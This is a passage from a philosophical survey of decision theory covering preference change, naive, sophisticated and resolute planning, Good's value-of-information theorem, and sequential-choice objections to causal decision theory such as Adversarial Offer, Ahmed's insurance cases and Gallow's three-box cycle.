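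Equilibrium theories have this drawback too. Gallow counts Arntzenius's theory as stable, because the best equilibrium depends only on the permitted information. In this problem, the equilibrium credence in A is 0.625, so both acts keep some credence. Joyce's rule would therefore permit either act, although the principle requires A. Skyrms's and Joyce's theories aren't stable in Gallow's sense, since their advice can depend on the agent's starting credences, but he says they violate the principle as well. Orthodox causal decision theory, which Armendt defends, satisfies it.

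Gallow also proves a version of the result for a weaker principle, which applies only if A and B lead to exactly the same outcome whenever E is false. This proof assumes that an agent can remove from her options any act that is certain to do worse than all the others. Orthodox causal decision theory violates that assumption. Suppose door P wins $100 and door X loses $100. Door Q holds $101 if an infallible predictor expected the agent to choose X, and is otherwise empty. If she is almost certain that she will choose X, then Q has the highest causal utility, even though choosing Q guarantees that she gets nothing. An agent who keeps deliberating avoids this mistake. X is always the worst act, so she loses her confidence that she will choose it and ends up certain that she will choose P.

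## Planning for a change of preference

In the problems so far, the agent's basic likes and dislikes stay the same while she decides. Johnny changes his mind about the button only because his beliefs about himself change. But people also expect to age, give in to temptation and acquire new tastes, and they often have to plan for these changes in advance. Whether an expected change should worry them depends on what will change.

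### Tastes, wants and evidence

The main distinction, which Arntzenius illustrates with fruit, is between a change in taste and a change in what someone wants for a particular time. Someone may like bananas better than oranges today and know that she will like oranges better tomorrow. If she has to order tomorrow's lunch now, she should order the orange, and tomorrow she will agree, because her preference about that lunch stays the same even though her taste changes. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, recalls a brother who hated broccoli and refused to learn to like it, because then he would end up eating it. The joke is that he judges a future meal by his present taste.

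Now suppose she wants a banana for tomorrow's lunch, but knows that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that same lunch. Desire Reflection forbids this sort of change. In an example of Pettigrew's with higher stakes, Fernando can sign a binding agreement that sends 10% of his pension to effective charities once he retires. He wants to sign, but he knows that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children. He doesn't expect to learn anything about charities or about his children that would explain the change.

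Evidence can also change what someone wants for a fixed occasion. The weak form of Desire Reflection covers only changes that come from conditionalising on evidence, so the two principles give these results:

| What she foresees | Desire Reflection | Weak Desire Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| She will like oranges more tomorrow, and already wants an orange for tomorrow's lunch | Allows it | Allows it |
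| She wants a banana for tomorrow's lunch but will come to want an orange, without learning anything | Forbids it | Doesn't apply |
| She wants a banana, but might switch if she finds that the bananas have gone brown | Allows it | Allows it |
| She wants a banana, but will switch to the orange whatever she learns about the fruit | Forbids it | Forbids it |

In *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, Spohn calls a change of preference extrinsic if a change of belief explains it and intrinsic otherwise. The two can be hard to tell apart. Someone who sees a climbing accident may lose all interest in climbing, even if she already knew exactly how dangerous it was. Evidence caused the change, but conditionalising doesn't explain it, so the weak principle doesn't apply to her.

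Some philosophers would count Fernando's change as a change of belief. Pettigrew attributes to Ralph Wedgwood the view that a person's desires reflect her beliefs about what is objectively valuable. On this view, Fernando violates Belief Reflection because he expects to become less confident that giving to charity is the better use of his money. Pettigrew rejects the view because it requires an implausibly strong objectivism about value. Even if it were true, the weak principle would apply only if Fernando's new opinion came from evidence, and growing old isn't obviously evidence about charity.

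### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

An agent who foresees a reversal can respond to it in several ways. A naive agent picks the plan she now likes best and takes the first step, without asking whether she will want to follow the rest of it. A sophisticated agent predicts what she will choose later and treats that as fixed when she chooses now. A resolute agent picks the plan she now likes best and carries it out even if she comes to prefer something else.

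The customer at Arntzenius's juice stand, who today prefers coffee by 10 cents but tomorrow will prefer juice by 10 cents, can illustrate all three. Suppose each change to her order costs 6 cents. If the drink she likes less counts as 0 and the one she likes more as 10, her possible plans have these values:

| Plan | By today's preferences | By tomorrow's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the order as juice | 0 | 10 |
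| Pay for coffee and keep it | 4 | −6 |
| Pay for coffee, then pay to go back to juice | −12 | −2 |

The naive customer pays 6 cents to switch from juice to coffee because she expects to keep the coffee. By the next day that money is spent, and another 6 cents will get her the juice, which she now prefers by 10 cents, so she pays again. She ends up with the juice she would have had anyway and 12 cents less. The sophisticated customer foresees that she would switch back, so she rules out keeping the coffee, compares 0 with −12 and stays with the juice. The resolute customer pays once, keeps the coffee and gets the plan worth 4 cents.

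Naive choice is hard to defend, because in this example it turns out worse than sophisticated choice by both days' preferences. The economist Robert Strotz, whose 1950s paper began the modern discussion, was particularly interested in the harm naive choice does. He and later Peter Hammond favoured sophisticated choice, and economists have mostly followed them. To apply it, they start with the last choice in the decision tree, work out what the agent will do there, and reason backwards to the first.

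The main objection to sophisticated choice is that the customer treats her later behaviour as something she can only predict, like a stranger's, and so gives up a plan she could have carried out by sticking to it. If she can't trust herself to stick to it, she may be able to bind herself, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens. The sophisticated customer would pay up to 4 cents for a guarantee that nobody could change the coffee order again.

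Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book. The obvious objection is that tomorrow the customer will prefer juice and be able to get it for less than she thinks it is worth, yet will turn it down because of a plan she no longer likes. Spohn points out that resolute choice violates separability, the principle that a later choice should depend only on the options still open at that point. He adds that resolute choice makes sense only if the earlier and later choosers are the same person, since one agent can't simply make up another's mind.

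Defenders of resolve often argue that people who resist temptation do better by their own standards. In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) replies that this argument fails if we judge how well an agent does by her preferences. For example, the resolute customer at the juice stand gets the worst result of the three by tomorrow's preferences. Thoma thinks the standard should instead be the more basic desires that an agent's preferences are supposed to reflect. If a tempted agent's preferences misrepresent those desires, she has a straightforward reason to resist. But this means she usually doesn't need a special theory of resolve.

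Spohn thinks sophisticated and resolute choice are each reasonable in some cases, and that a decision tree doesn't contain enough information to show which one a case calls for. In one example, a brochure he reads late at night makes him want a €3,000 holiday. He can commit himself to booking it in the morning, or sleep on it and take a 50% chance of no longer wanting to go. In another, he is about to walk down a street full of hawkers. He can ignore them, or listen and take a 50% chance of wanting to buy something he now regards as junk. The two trees are the same, since each lets him either fix his present preference or risk its reversal. Yet it seems sensible to sleep on the holiday and to ignore the hawkers.

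Spohn suggests that the missing information is whether the agent regards her later state as better or worse for making the decision. This seems right, and it fits Arntzenius's argument from the better-informed friend, which also depends on the later self being better placed to judge. But Spohn admits that he doesn't know how to build this information into a theory. His suggestion also doesn't help Fernando, who may think that neither his working self nor his retired self is the better judge.

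### Whose preferences should count

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She values conformity only a little more than self-direction, so police work would frustrate her as she is now. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. If she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity much more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now. Suppose the values are as follows:

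| | By her present values | By the values she would have later in that job |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 |
| Police officer | 3 | 7 |

Yoaav Isaacs defends the simplest proposal, which is that only Aneri's present preferences count, so she should choose conservation. One argument for it is that decision theory is about how to pursue the ends people have, not ends they have yet to adopt. Aneri may also care now about how content she will be later. If so, the 3 in the table should already reflect that concern, and adding the 7 would count it twice. This works well for people who sympathise with their future selves, but it is less convincing for someone like Fernando, who foresees what his retired self will want and can use a binding contract to overrule it.

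If only the later self's preferences count, Aneri should join the police, because 7 is more than 6. Pettigrew objects that on this view she should accept any change in her values, however drastic, if the new ones would be better satisfied. He doubts that someone willing to do that could be said to value anything.

People often defer to a later self by reasoning "I'll be glad I did it". Pettigrew takes an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman's work on this reasoning. Deborah wants a baby, but she has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around the age of forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. Either way, she will love the child she has and be glad she didn't have a different one. She will therefore later prefer whichever choice she made, although she now clearly prefers to wait.

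Pettigrew thinks this reasoning also makes the wrong comparison. Suppose one pill makes a diner love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, while another makes her hate sorbet and hate chocolate slightly less. She can order the first pill with sorbet or the second pill with chocolate. Either way, she will end up preferring chocolate to sorbet, but she should obviously order the first pill with sorbet. Her choice should depend on how much she will like the dessert she gets, not on how she will rank it against the other one. The example need not conflict with Piaf's maxim, because the diner may wish for chocolate without wishing that she had taken the second pill, which would have made her hate it.

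Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested asking which preferences one would prefer to have. This helps someone who watches reality television and wishes he liked Handel. But preferences about preferences can change too, and Pettigrew sees no reason why they should always overrule a person's other preferences.

His own proposal is a weighted combination. The agent uses her present credences, but replaces her present utilities with an average of her past, present and future ones:

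EU(A) = the sum, over states S, of Cr(S, supposing A) × (w₁U₁(S) + … + wₙUₙ(S))

Each U is Aneri's utility function at one time in state S, and the weights w add up to 1. If she gives her present self weight w and her later self weight 1 − w, police work is worth 3w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 4w. She should join the police only if w is less than 1/4.

Pettigrew bases the weights on how closely the selves are connected, through shared memories and beliefs or through similar values. A past self can also have a claim because the present self benefits from its sacrifices. The weights usually change as the present self changes, so an agent who follows his rule can foreseeably reverse her preferences and pay to undo her decisions. Arif Ahmed made a similar complaint about Derek Parfit's view that people may care less about distant future selves.

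Pettigrew replies that being open to exploitation isn't irrational in itself. The agent loses money only if someone makes her a particular series of offers, and she may have no reason to expect them. Fixed equal weights would remove the problem, but he thinks they would alienate people from their own decisions by giving remote selves as much say as the present one. If his reply is good, it also weakens Arntzenius's money pump argument for Desire Reflection, though not the argument from the friend.

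A more technical problem is that the rule's verdicts can depend on how finely the agent describes the outcomes. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, and his later beliefs about whether she is an introvert will affect what he values in a child. If he treats being Sophie's parent as a single outcome, adopting is worth 2. If he distinguishes an introverted Sophie from an extroverted one, it is worth 0. Not adopting is worth 1 either way, so the rule favours adopting only under the coarser description. The verdicts differ because each later self's utility for the coarser outcome already reflects that self's beliefs about Sophie, while the finer calculation uses only his present beliefs. Pettigrew responds that one level of description is the right one.

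All these proposals except the first require the agent to have some idea of what she will come to value. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul argues that this is sometimes impossible. People don't know what it is like to be a parent until they become one, and becoming one may change what they care about most. Friedman (2015) reconstructs the argument in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*. A rational choice requires preferences based on information about the outcomes. People usually get this information by imagining each outcome, which doesn't work for an entirely new kind of experience. They could rely on other people's reports instead, but Paul thinks their choice would then be inauthentic.

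Friedman answers that decision theory doesn't require informed preferences, so Paul's own requirements create the difficulty. People can also know enough to form a rational preference without knowing exactly how something feels. Even Paul allows that someone who has never met a shark can rationally prefer not to be mauled by one.

Pettigrew proposes that the agent treat her future utilities like anything else she is unsure of. If 70% of people like her value parenthood at 8 and 30% value it at −2, her expected utility for it is 5. This seems a reasonable way to handle ignorance if she can tell which people are like her. If Paul is right that she can't, she can't calculate an expectation of her later desires, so she can't compare it with her present ones as Desire Reflection requires.

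### When free information can't hurt

Where evidence explains a change of preference, an agent usually has good reason to welcome it. The reason is Good's theorem, which Skyrms applied to deliberation: under certain conditions, free information never lowers the expected utility of a choice. Suppose an agent can learn which one of the claims E₁ to Eₙ is true before she chooses. Let V(A) be the value she now gives to act A, and Vᵢ(A) the value she will give it if she learns Eᵢ. The proof is short:

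1. If she chooses now, she chooses the act with the highest present value. Call it B.
2. The present value of B is the average of its later values, which is the sum of Cr(Eᵢ) × Vᵢ(B) over all the Eᵢ.
3. If she learns Eᵢ first, she can still choose B, and she will choose something else only if it is then worth at least as much.
4. So on average she expects to do at least as well by learning first. She expects to do better if some possible answer would make her strictly prefer another act.

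Spohn illustrates the gain with a medical example. A patient thinks it 50% likely that he has a certain disease. Treatment is worth 2 if he has it and −2 if he doesn't, while no treatment is worth −10 if he has it and 2 if he doesn't. Without more information, he should take the treatment, which has an expected utility of 0. A free test has a 25% chance of proving that he has the disease, a 25% chance of proving that he doesn't, and a 50% chance of being inconclusive. If he takes the test first, his expected utility is 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.

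The theorem assumes that the agent is sure that what she learns is true, that she will conditionalise on it, and that she will then choose the best act by the same basic utilities. It also assumes that learning itself does not lower her utility or change her options, and that her decision to learn is not evidence about the facts that matter.

Spohn's companion example shows what happens if the later beliefs may be false. A train leaves at either 8 or 11, and the payoffs for going to the station early or late are the same as those for treatment and no treatment. If the traveller doesn't write down both times, there is a 25% chance that he will forget that the train might leave at 8 and go late, which is worth −4 by his present credences. There is an equal chance that he will forget that it might leave at 11 and go early, as he would have done anyway. Not writing the times down therefore lowers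 his expected utility from 0 to −1.

Spohn says the patient and the traveller have the same decision tree, which would again show that such trees leave something out. But the credences he gives fit only the patient, because they imply that whatever the agent becomes convinced of is true. The traveller should think that if he becomes convinced the train leaves at 11, he is as likely to be wrong as right. Both men satisfy the averaged form of Belief Reflection, since each expects his later credence to average 0.5, but only the patient satisfies the conditional form. These two cases therefore don't support Spohn's conclusion, though the cases of the holiday and the hawkers still do.

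### Paying not to look

Step 2 of Good's proof relies on Weak Desire Reflection, so the proof fails for an evidential decision theorist in Newcomb's problem. Suppose Mary can look inside both boxes for free before she chooses, and the predictor is 90% reliable about her final choice whether or not she looks. If she doesn't look, she takes only box A, which she values at $9. If she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, because she will see an extra dollar and want it. She knows this, so her expected payoff if she looks is 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2, and she would pay up to $7 not to look. The evidential theorist in Wells's example paid to avoid a signal light for a similar reason.

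Good's proof requires the averaged form of Desire Reflection, so anyone who, like Schwarz, keeps only the conditional form for evidential desirability cannot use the proof.

A causal theorist thinks the payment is a waste because, whatever box A contains, Mary ends up $8 worse off if she pays $7 and takes only that box than if she looks for free and takes both. An evidentialist can answer that people who pay $1, for example, not to look end up with an average of $8, while people who look end up with $2. This is the argument from riches again, and it is no more decisive here than it was before.

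Whether Mary pays to avoid looking also depends on how she plans. If she is naive, she looks because it is free, still intending to take only box A, and then takes both. If she is sophisticated, she pays not to look. If she is resolute, she can look and take only box A whatever she sees, which is worth 9 to her without any fee. But one time in ten she will find box A empty and have to leave a dollar she can see in box B, even though taking it would then be the right choice under both evidential and causal decision theory.

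A causal theorist wouldn't pay to avoid looking, since she takes both boxes either way. Her theory satisfies Weak Desire Reflection, so Good's theorem applies to her whenever its other conditions hold. When they don't, she too may prefer ignorance. For example, she has a causal reason to avoid a genetic test if her insurer would see the result and raise her premium.

An agent may also give up utility to avoid information if she divides the possibilities too coarsely. With a single causal situation, the student who can hear her exam result from an oracle will decide not to study, whatever the result. Before she hears it, studying is worth 7 to her and not studying is worth 4, so she would give up as much as 3 to avoid hearing it. With finer causal situations, she has no reason to give up anything.

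Finer situations don't help if the decision to look is itself evidence. Suppose a harmless gene makes people curious, and Mary is undecided whether to open a letter that contains nothing useful. Her credence that she has the gene is 0.9 given that she opens it, 0.1 given that she doesn't, and 0.5 overall. Afterwards someone will offer her a bet that wins $1 if she has the gene and loses $2 if she doesn't. She will refuse the bet if she leaves the letter shut but accept it if she opens the letter, because it will then be worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 70 cents to her. But by her present credences, accepting the bet is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −50 cents. Opening the letter would cause her to accept, so as a causal theorist she would pay up to 50 cents to leave it shut.

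The two evaluations differ because Mary's later self would have conditionalised on having opened the letter, which her present self can't do. If she deliberates further, she becomes more confident that she will leave the letter shut and therefore that she lacks the gene. Once she is certain that she won't open it, she would pay up to $1.70 to keep it shut. An evidential theorist would instead pay up to 70 cents to open it.

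## Sequential choices that challenge causal decision theory

A causal theorist may pay to keep a letter shut because opening it would give her later self new evidence about a gene. Critics have since described cases in which she pays to avoid a later choice or undo an earlier one, even though all she learns in between is what she has done. Some critics think these payments refute causal decision theory.

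### Adversarial Offer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) begins with a single choice called Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% accurate.

If he buys a box, there is a 25% chance that it contains the $3. The seller therefore expects to gain $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. An evidential theorist expects to lose the same amount by buying a box, so he buys nothing.

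A causal theorist instead uses his unconditional credences about the prediction. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his credences that the seller expected him to buy box 1, box 2 or neither. Box 1 contains $3 unless she expected him to buy it, so its causal utility is 3(p₀ + p₂) − 1. The causal utility of box 2 is 3(p₀ + p₁) − 1. The two sums in brackets add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, and that box has a causal utility of at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50. Buying nothing is worth $0, so he buys a box if he acts on his initial credences.

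Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is worth only 75 cents on average, and he wishes he had bought the other one. Death in Damascus involves the same instability, but here another person profits from it and so has a reason to create the situation.

The seller can profit even if she predicts correctly only 60% of the time, by putting $2.20 in a box instead of $3. The buyer still expects a profit of at least 10 cents from one of the boxes, and the seller expects to gain 12 cents ($1 − 0.4 × $2.20). Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it had lost, over about 2.2 million rounds against people.

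A buyer would profit by choosing between the boxes with a coin toss that the seller couldn't predict. But, as in the random coin case, a causal theorist never strictly prefers to toss the coin. The seller could also watch him and empty both boxes if she saw a coin. Tossing it would then cause him to lose money, so he would go back to choosing a box without it.

### Paying to avoid the offer

The buyer in Adversarial Offer loses money only on average. To produce a certain loss, Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer if he pays her 20 cents. He reasons as follows:

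1. If he doesn't pay, he will buy a box on Tuesday, though he may not know which one.
2. Whichever box he buys will have a 25% chance of containing $3, so facing the offer is worth 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −$0.25.
3. Paying is worth −$0.20, so he should pay.

He has now lost 20 cents for certain, when he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. The argument depends on him treating Tuesday's choice differently on the two days. On Monday he predicts what he will buy, so he takes account of its correlation with what the seller expected, but on Tuesday he is making the choice and ignores that correlation. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that he can't commit on Monday to buying nothing.

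In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer (2021) bases a more general objection on what he calls the Guaranteed Principle. As *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* explains the principle's two main terms, an act forces an outcome if the agent is certain to get that outcome by choosing the act, and guarantees an outcome if it leaves her with a later choice that would yield it. Paying on Monday forces a loss of 20 cents, while refusing guarantees that the buyer can break even. Spencer argues that rational preferences obey the principle and that a causal theorist's do not.

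People who expect to choose badly can have good reason to break this principle. A gambler may sensibly pay to be kept out of a casino, even though he could go in and not bet. An evidential theorist who knew he would become a causal theorist overnight would also pay the 20 cents. But a committed causal theorist can't justify paying in this way, because he thinks buying a box on Tuesday will be rational.

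One possible repair is for the buyer to follow on Tuesday the policy he would have committed to on Monday, much as a resolute agent would. Buying nothing is 20 cents better than paying to cancel, whatever the seller predicted, so he no longer pays. But this doesn't help when he faces Adversarial Offer alone, with no earlier choice. The repair can also make a later decision depend on an irrelevant earlier choice. Suppose an agent is offered a peppermint the day before a predictor scans her brain for Newcomb's problem. That day she would want to commit to one-boxing, so on one reading of the repair, having had the choice about the peppermint requires her to take one box later.

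Oesterheld and Conitzer think a version of causal decision theory with imprecise credences might do better. The buyer would consider several sets of credences, including one in which box 1 is probably empty and one in which box 2 is probably empty, and judge each act by the set that gives it the lowest expected value. He would then buy nothing, and he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

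### Staying undecided

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that the buyer shouldn't act on the credences he had before he deliberated. On Schwarz's version of the theory, the buyer may choose only a ratifiable act, and none of his options is ratifiable. If he decides on one box, the other looks better. If he decides to buy nothing, he will think that both boxes are probably full. He should therefore remain undecided between the boxes.

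If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, he has at least an even chance of getting the money. He expects to gain at least 50 cents, so he has no reason to pay on Monday. He also does better than an evidential theorist. Schwarz's reply therefore removes the loss in this version.

If the seller can foresee which box the buyer will end up with, no decision or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is still better than buying a box, and if so, the buyer again has no reason to pay. Alternatively, perhaps no act on Tuesday is either permissible or forbidden. It would then make sense for the buyer to pay 20 cents if he expected, for whatever reason, to buy a box. Schwarz isn't sure how bad this would be, but he points out that the theory would not have licensed buying the box.

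For predictors this good, the reply mostly replaces one problem with another. A causal theorist still has to explain why buying nothing is better, and the theories discussed so far don't make this easy. Under Joyce's rule, a buyer in equilibrium may pick either box, and a seller who can foresee his pick will profit. Gallow's method of scoring pairs of acts favours buying. Suppose the seller's errors are evenly divided. If the buyer takes a box, he thinks he is 25 cents worse off than if he had bought nothing. If he buys nothing, he thinks each box has an 87.5% chance of being full, so he is about $1.63 worse off than if he had bought one. Ranking the acts by how good each looks once he has chosen it would favour buying nothing, but that is ranking them by their evidential values.

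### Ahmed's insurance cases

Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), had already used sequences of choices against causal decision theory. In Newcomb Insurance, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, but before she sees what is inside, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. A bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Her total payoffs are:

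| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

A sophisticated agent first works out how she will bet. She trusts the predictor, so she will bet "right". Given that bet, one-boxing is better if she thinks the predictor expected it, and two-boxing is better otherwise. She will therefore follow the first plan or the third. But the fourth plan pays $50 more than the first whatever the prediction was, and the second pays $50 more than the third.

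Ahmed targets the simplest argument for two-boxing, which says that nobody should choose an act if she knows that a particular alternative would have left her better off. He thinks that anyone who accepts this principle for single acts should also accept it for sequences. Causal theorists violate the sequential principle here, so he concludes that they have no motivation for the single-act principle.

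Weirich (2015), in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, replies that an agent directly controls only her present choice. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, makes a similar point. The first and fourth plans differ in both steps, so the agent can't switch between them by changing only one step. While she is choosing boxes, she has to treat her later bet like another person's act. This seems a good reason to accept the principle for single acts only. It also implies that she may choose differently if she makes both choices at once, even though she has the same goals and learns nothing relevant between the stages.

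In Ahmed's other case, Psycho Insurance, an agent can press a button that costs her $1 if a predictor expected her to press it and gains her $1 if not. She can then bet that the prediction was right, which wins her 50 cents if it was and loses her $1.50 if it wasn't. The predictor is right at least 75% of the time. If she presses the button and takes the bet, she loses 50 cents whatever the prediction was.

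| Plan | Predictor expected her to press | Predictor expected her not to press |
|---|---|---|
| Press and bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, don't bet | −$1 | $1 |
| Don't press, bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

The agent knows that she will take the bet. If her credence that the predictor expected her to press is above 0.5, pressing has the higher causal utility, and she loses 50 cents whatever the prediction was. Ahmed calls this a diachronic Dutch book.

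Schwarz replies that the agent's credence shouldn't stay above 0.5. Once she expects to bet, pressing and not pressing are both stable. But pressing always costs her 50 cents, while not pressing is worth about 50 cents if she is confident in the predictor. If she must choose the best equilibrium, she doesn't press. A theory that allows any equilibrium seems to let her press.

Pressing may not be stable even if she is confident that she will press and that the predictor foresaw it. If she were not to press after all, she might still believe that the predictor had expected her to press. She would then think the prediction was wrong, refuse the bet and lose nothing. This depends on what she would believe if she did something she is now sure she won't do.

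### Plans and their steps

In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz asks when a causal theorist can carry out a plan that she could rationally choose. He modifies Newcomb Insurance by giving the agent a fair coin, which she can toss to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can foresee a decision to toss the coin, but not how it will land. If she could choose a whole plan at once, the only rational plan would be to toss the coin and bet "wrong". Her average payoff would be $75, with $50 from an even chance of the $100 and $25 from the bet.

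If she makes the choices separately and settles on the best equilibrium each time, she one-boxes and bets "right". She doesn't carry out the plan, but she gets $125. Being able to settle both choices at once would be bad news for her, because she could no longer rationally settle on one-boxing and the box would be less likely to contain $100. A permissive causal theorist may carry out the plan, but she may also one-box and get the $125.

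An agent who always chooses the best equilibrium can also abandon a plan halfway. Suppose she can press a first button and then a second. If an infallible predictor expected her to press only the first, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. If it expected anything else, she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. At the start, the only stable plan is to press both, which pays $10. But after she has pressed the first button, stopping there is also stable and pays $12, so she no longer wants to press the second.

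Schwarz proves that this can't happen to a permissive causal theorist. If a plan is best on the supposition that she will follow it, then the rest of the plan is still best after she has carried out the first part. But the proof compares complete continuations of the plan and does not guarantee that each single step is best.

Schwarz's *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)* uses a case called Middle Knowledge to show how a single step can fail. An agent can go through the left door and take $7, or go through the right door and choose between a black box and a white box. A psychologist has worked out which box she would take if she went right, and has put $10 in that box and nothing in the other. The agent doesn't know which box holds the money.

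Suppose she is sure that she will go left. She evaluates her plans as follows:

- go left and take the $7: 7
- go right and take the black box: 0.5 × 10 = 5
- go right and take the white box: 0.5 × 10 = 5

Going left is the best plan, and she expects to follow it. But at the doors she decides only whether to go left or right. If she went right, something would make her reach for one of the boxes, and the psychologist has put the $10 in whichever box that is. Going right would therefore almost certainly get her $10, so she shouldn't take the first step of the plan.

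The two calculations differ because each complete plan specifies a box and is evaluated with the location of the money held fixed. Her credence that the money is in the black box is only 0.5, but she is almost certain that it is in the box she would take. Schwarz proposes allowing plans that leave a later choice open. The plan "go right", which doesn't specify a box, is worth about 10, so going left is no longer the best plan. This seems the natural solution, and it makes Middle Knowledge an objection to one way of evaluating plans more than to causal decision theory itself.

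### Gallow's cycle

Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle* (2021), describes a harder case for causal theorists. An agent can have one of three boxes. A predictor, who is 80% reliable and equally likely to err in either direction, has put money or a bill in them according to which box he expects her to end up with:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
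| Box B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Box C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

She tells an assistant which box she wants. If she says A, the assistant removes C as an option and offers to switch her to B for $60. If a is her credence that she will stay with A, staying has a causal utility of 70a − 70 and switching has a causal utility of 70a − 60. Switching is $10 better at every value of a, so she pays. She would likewise pay to switch to C if she had asked for B, or to A if she had asked for C. Whichever box she ends up with is worth $0 on average, so she loses an average of $60, which she could have kept by asking for that box at the start and staying with it.

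Deliberation doesn't help her, because switching looks better however confident she is that she will stay. Gallow's argument relies only on the principle that an agent choosing between two acts should choose the one that would have the higher causal utility whichever she chose. Arntzenius, Joyce, Skyrms and Gallow all accept this principle.

The case also seems to show that an irrelevant option can change what is rational. A causal theorist must reject A if B is the only alternative, but when C is also available, she may choose A unless all three boxes are forbidden. Gallow answers that C is relevant because it is worse than A and better than B in pairwise choices, so adding it gives the causal theorist a new reason to prefer A to B. This explains why her preferences depend on which options are available, but it doesn't prevent her from losing $60.

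Gallow accepts the loss and calls it an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". An agent who can't bind her future self is like a group of people who each act rationally but end up worse off because they can't coordinate. Schwarz objects that such tragedies don't arise among people who all care only about the group's total. The agent wants to maximise the same total at both stages, so her earlier and later selves have nothing to compete over.

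Schwarz thinks the case is more like Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictions are perfect, and a causal theorist and an evidential theorist both ask for A. The predictor knows that the causal theorist will switch to B, so her box A contains −$100 and her box B contains $0. The evidential theorist will stay with A, so her box A contains $0 and her box B contains $100. In this sense the causal theorist has worse boxes to choose from.

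But we can also compare people who end up with the same box. Suppose a causal theorist finishes with B, and an evidential theorist asked for B and kept it. Both faced boxes with the same contents, but the causal theorist is $60 poorer. This supports Gallow's view that causal theorists can't blame the loss on worse opportunities, as they do in Newcomb's problem.

### Whether the losses refute the theory

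Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that Adversarial Offer is a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox causal decision theory. A defender can reply that their figure of −25 cents is an evidential expectation, which causal theorists already reject as a guide to choice. But buyers who follow the orthodox theory lose money in the long run, and unlike two-boxers, they can't say that the predictor left them no better option, because they could have kept their dollar.

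The opt-out version avoids the dispute about expectations, because the buyer loses 20 cents for certain. The causal theorist can instead reply that on Monday he can't control what he will do on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit that some changes of mind over time are defensible. A causal theorist would pay to commit to one-boxing before a predictor scans her brain, but after the scan she takes both boxes, because she can no longer affect their contents. Evidential theorists also change their minds if they see what the boxes contain. But nothing like a scan or a look inside the boxes happens between Monday and Tuesday, so the buyer's evaluation changes only because his theory treats a present act differently from a future one.

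This is a strong objection to the plain theory, since the buyer has only followed it. The objection is weaker against a theory that tells him to stay undecided, unless the seller can also predict how his indecision will end. Gallow's case applies to both kinds of theory.

The more general defence is that a predictable loss doesn't show that any single choice was irrational. Evidential theorists can suffer avoidable losses too, as when Mary pays not to look inside the boxes. Weatherson also argues that a theory's average winnings are a poor test of it. But causal theorists who rely on this defence have to give up some of their own arguments. Gallow concedes that they can no longer use Wells's case, in which an evidential theorist pays to avoid seeing a light, because a causal theorist in a version of the three-box problem likewise makes $60 less than an evidential theorist, whatever the predictor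 expected.
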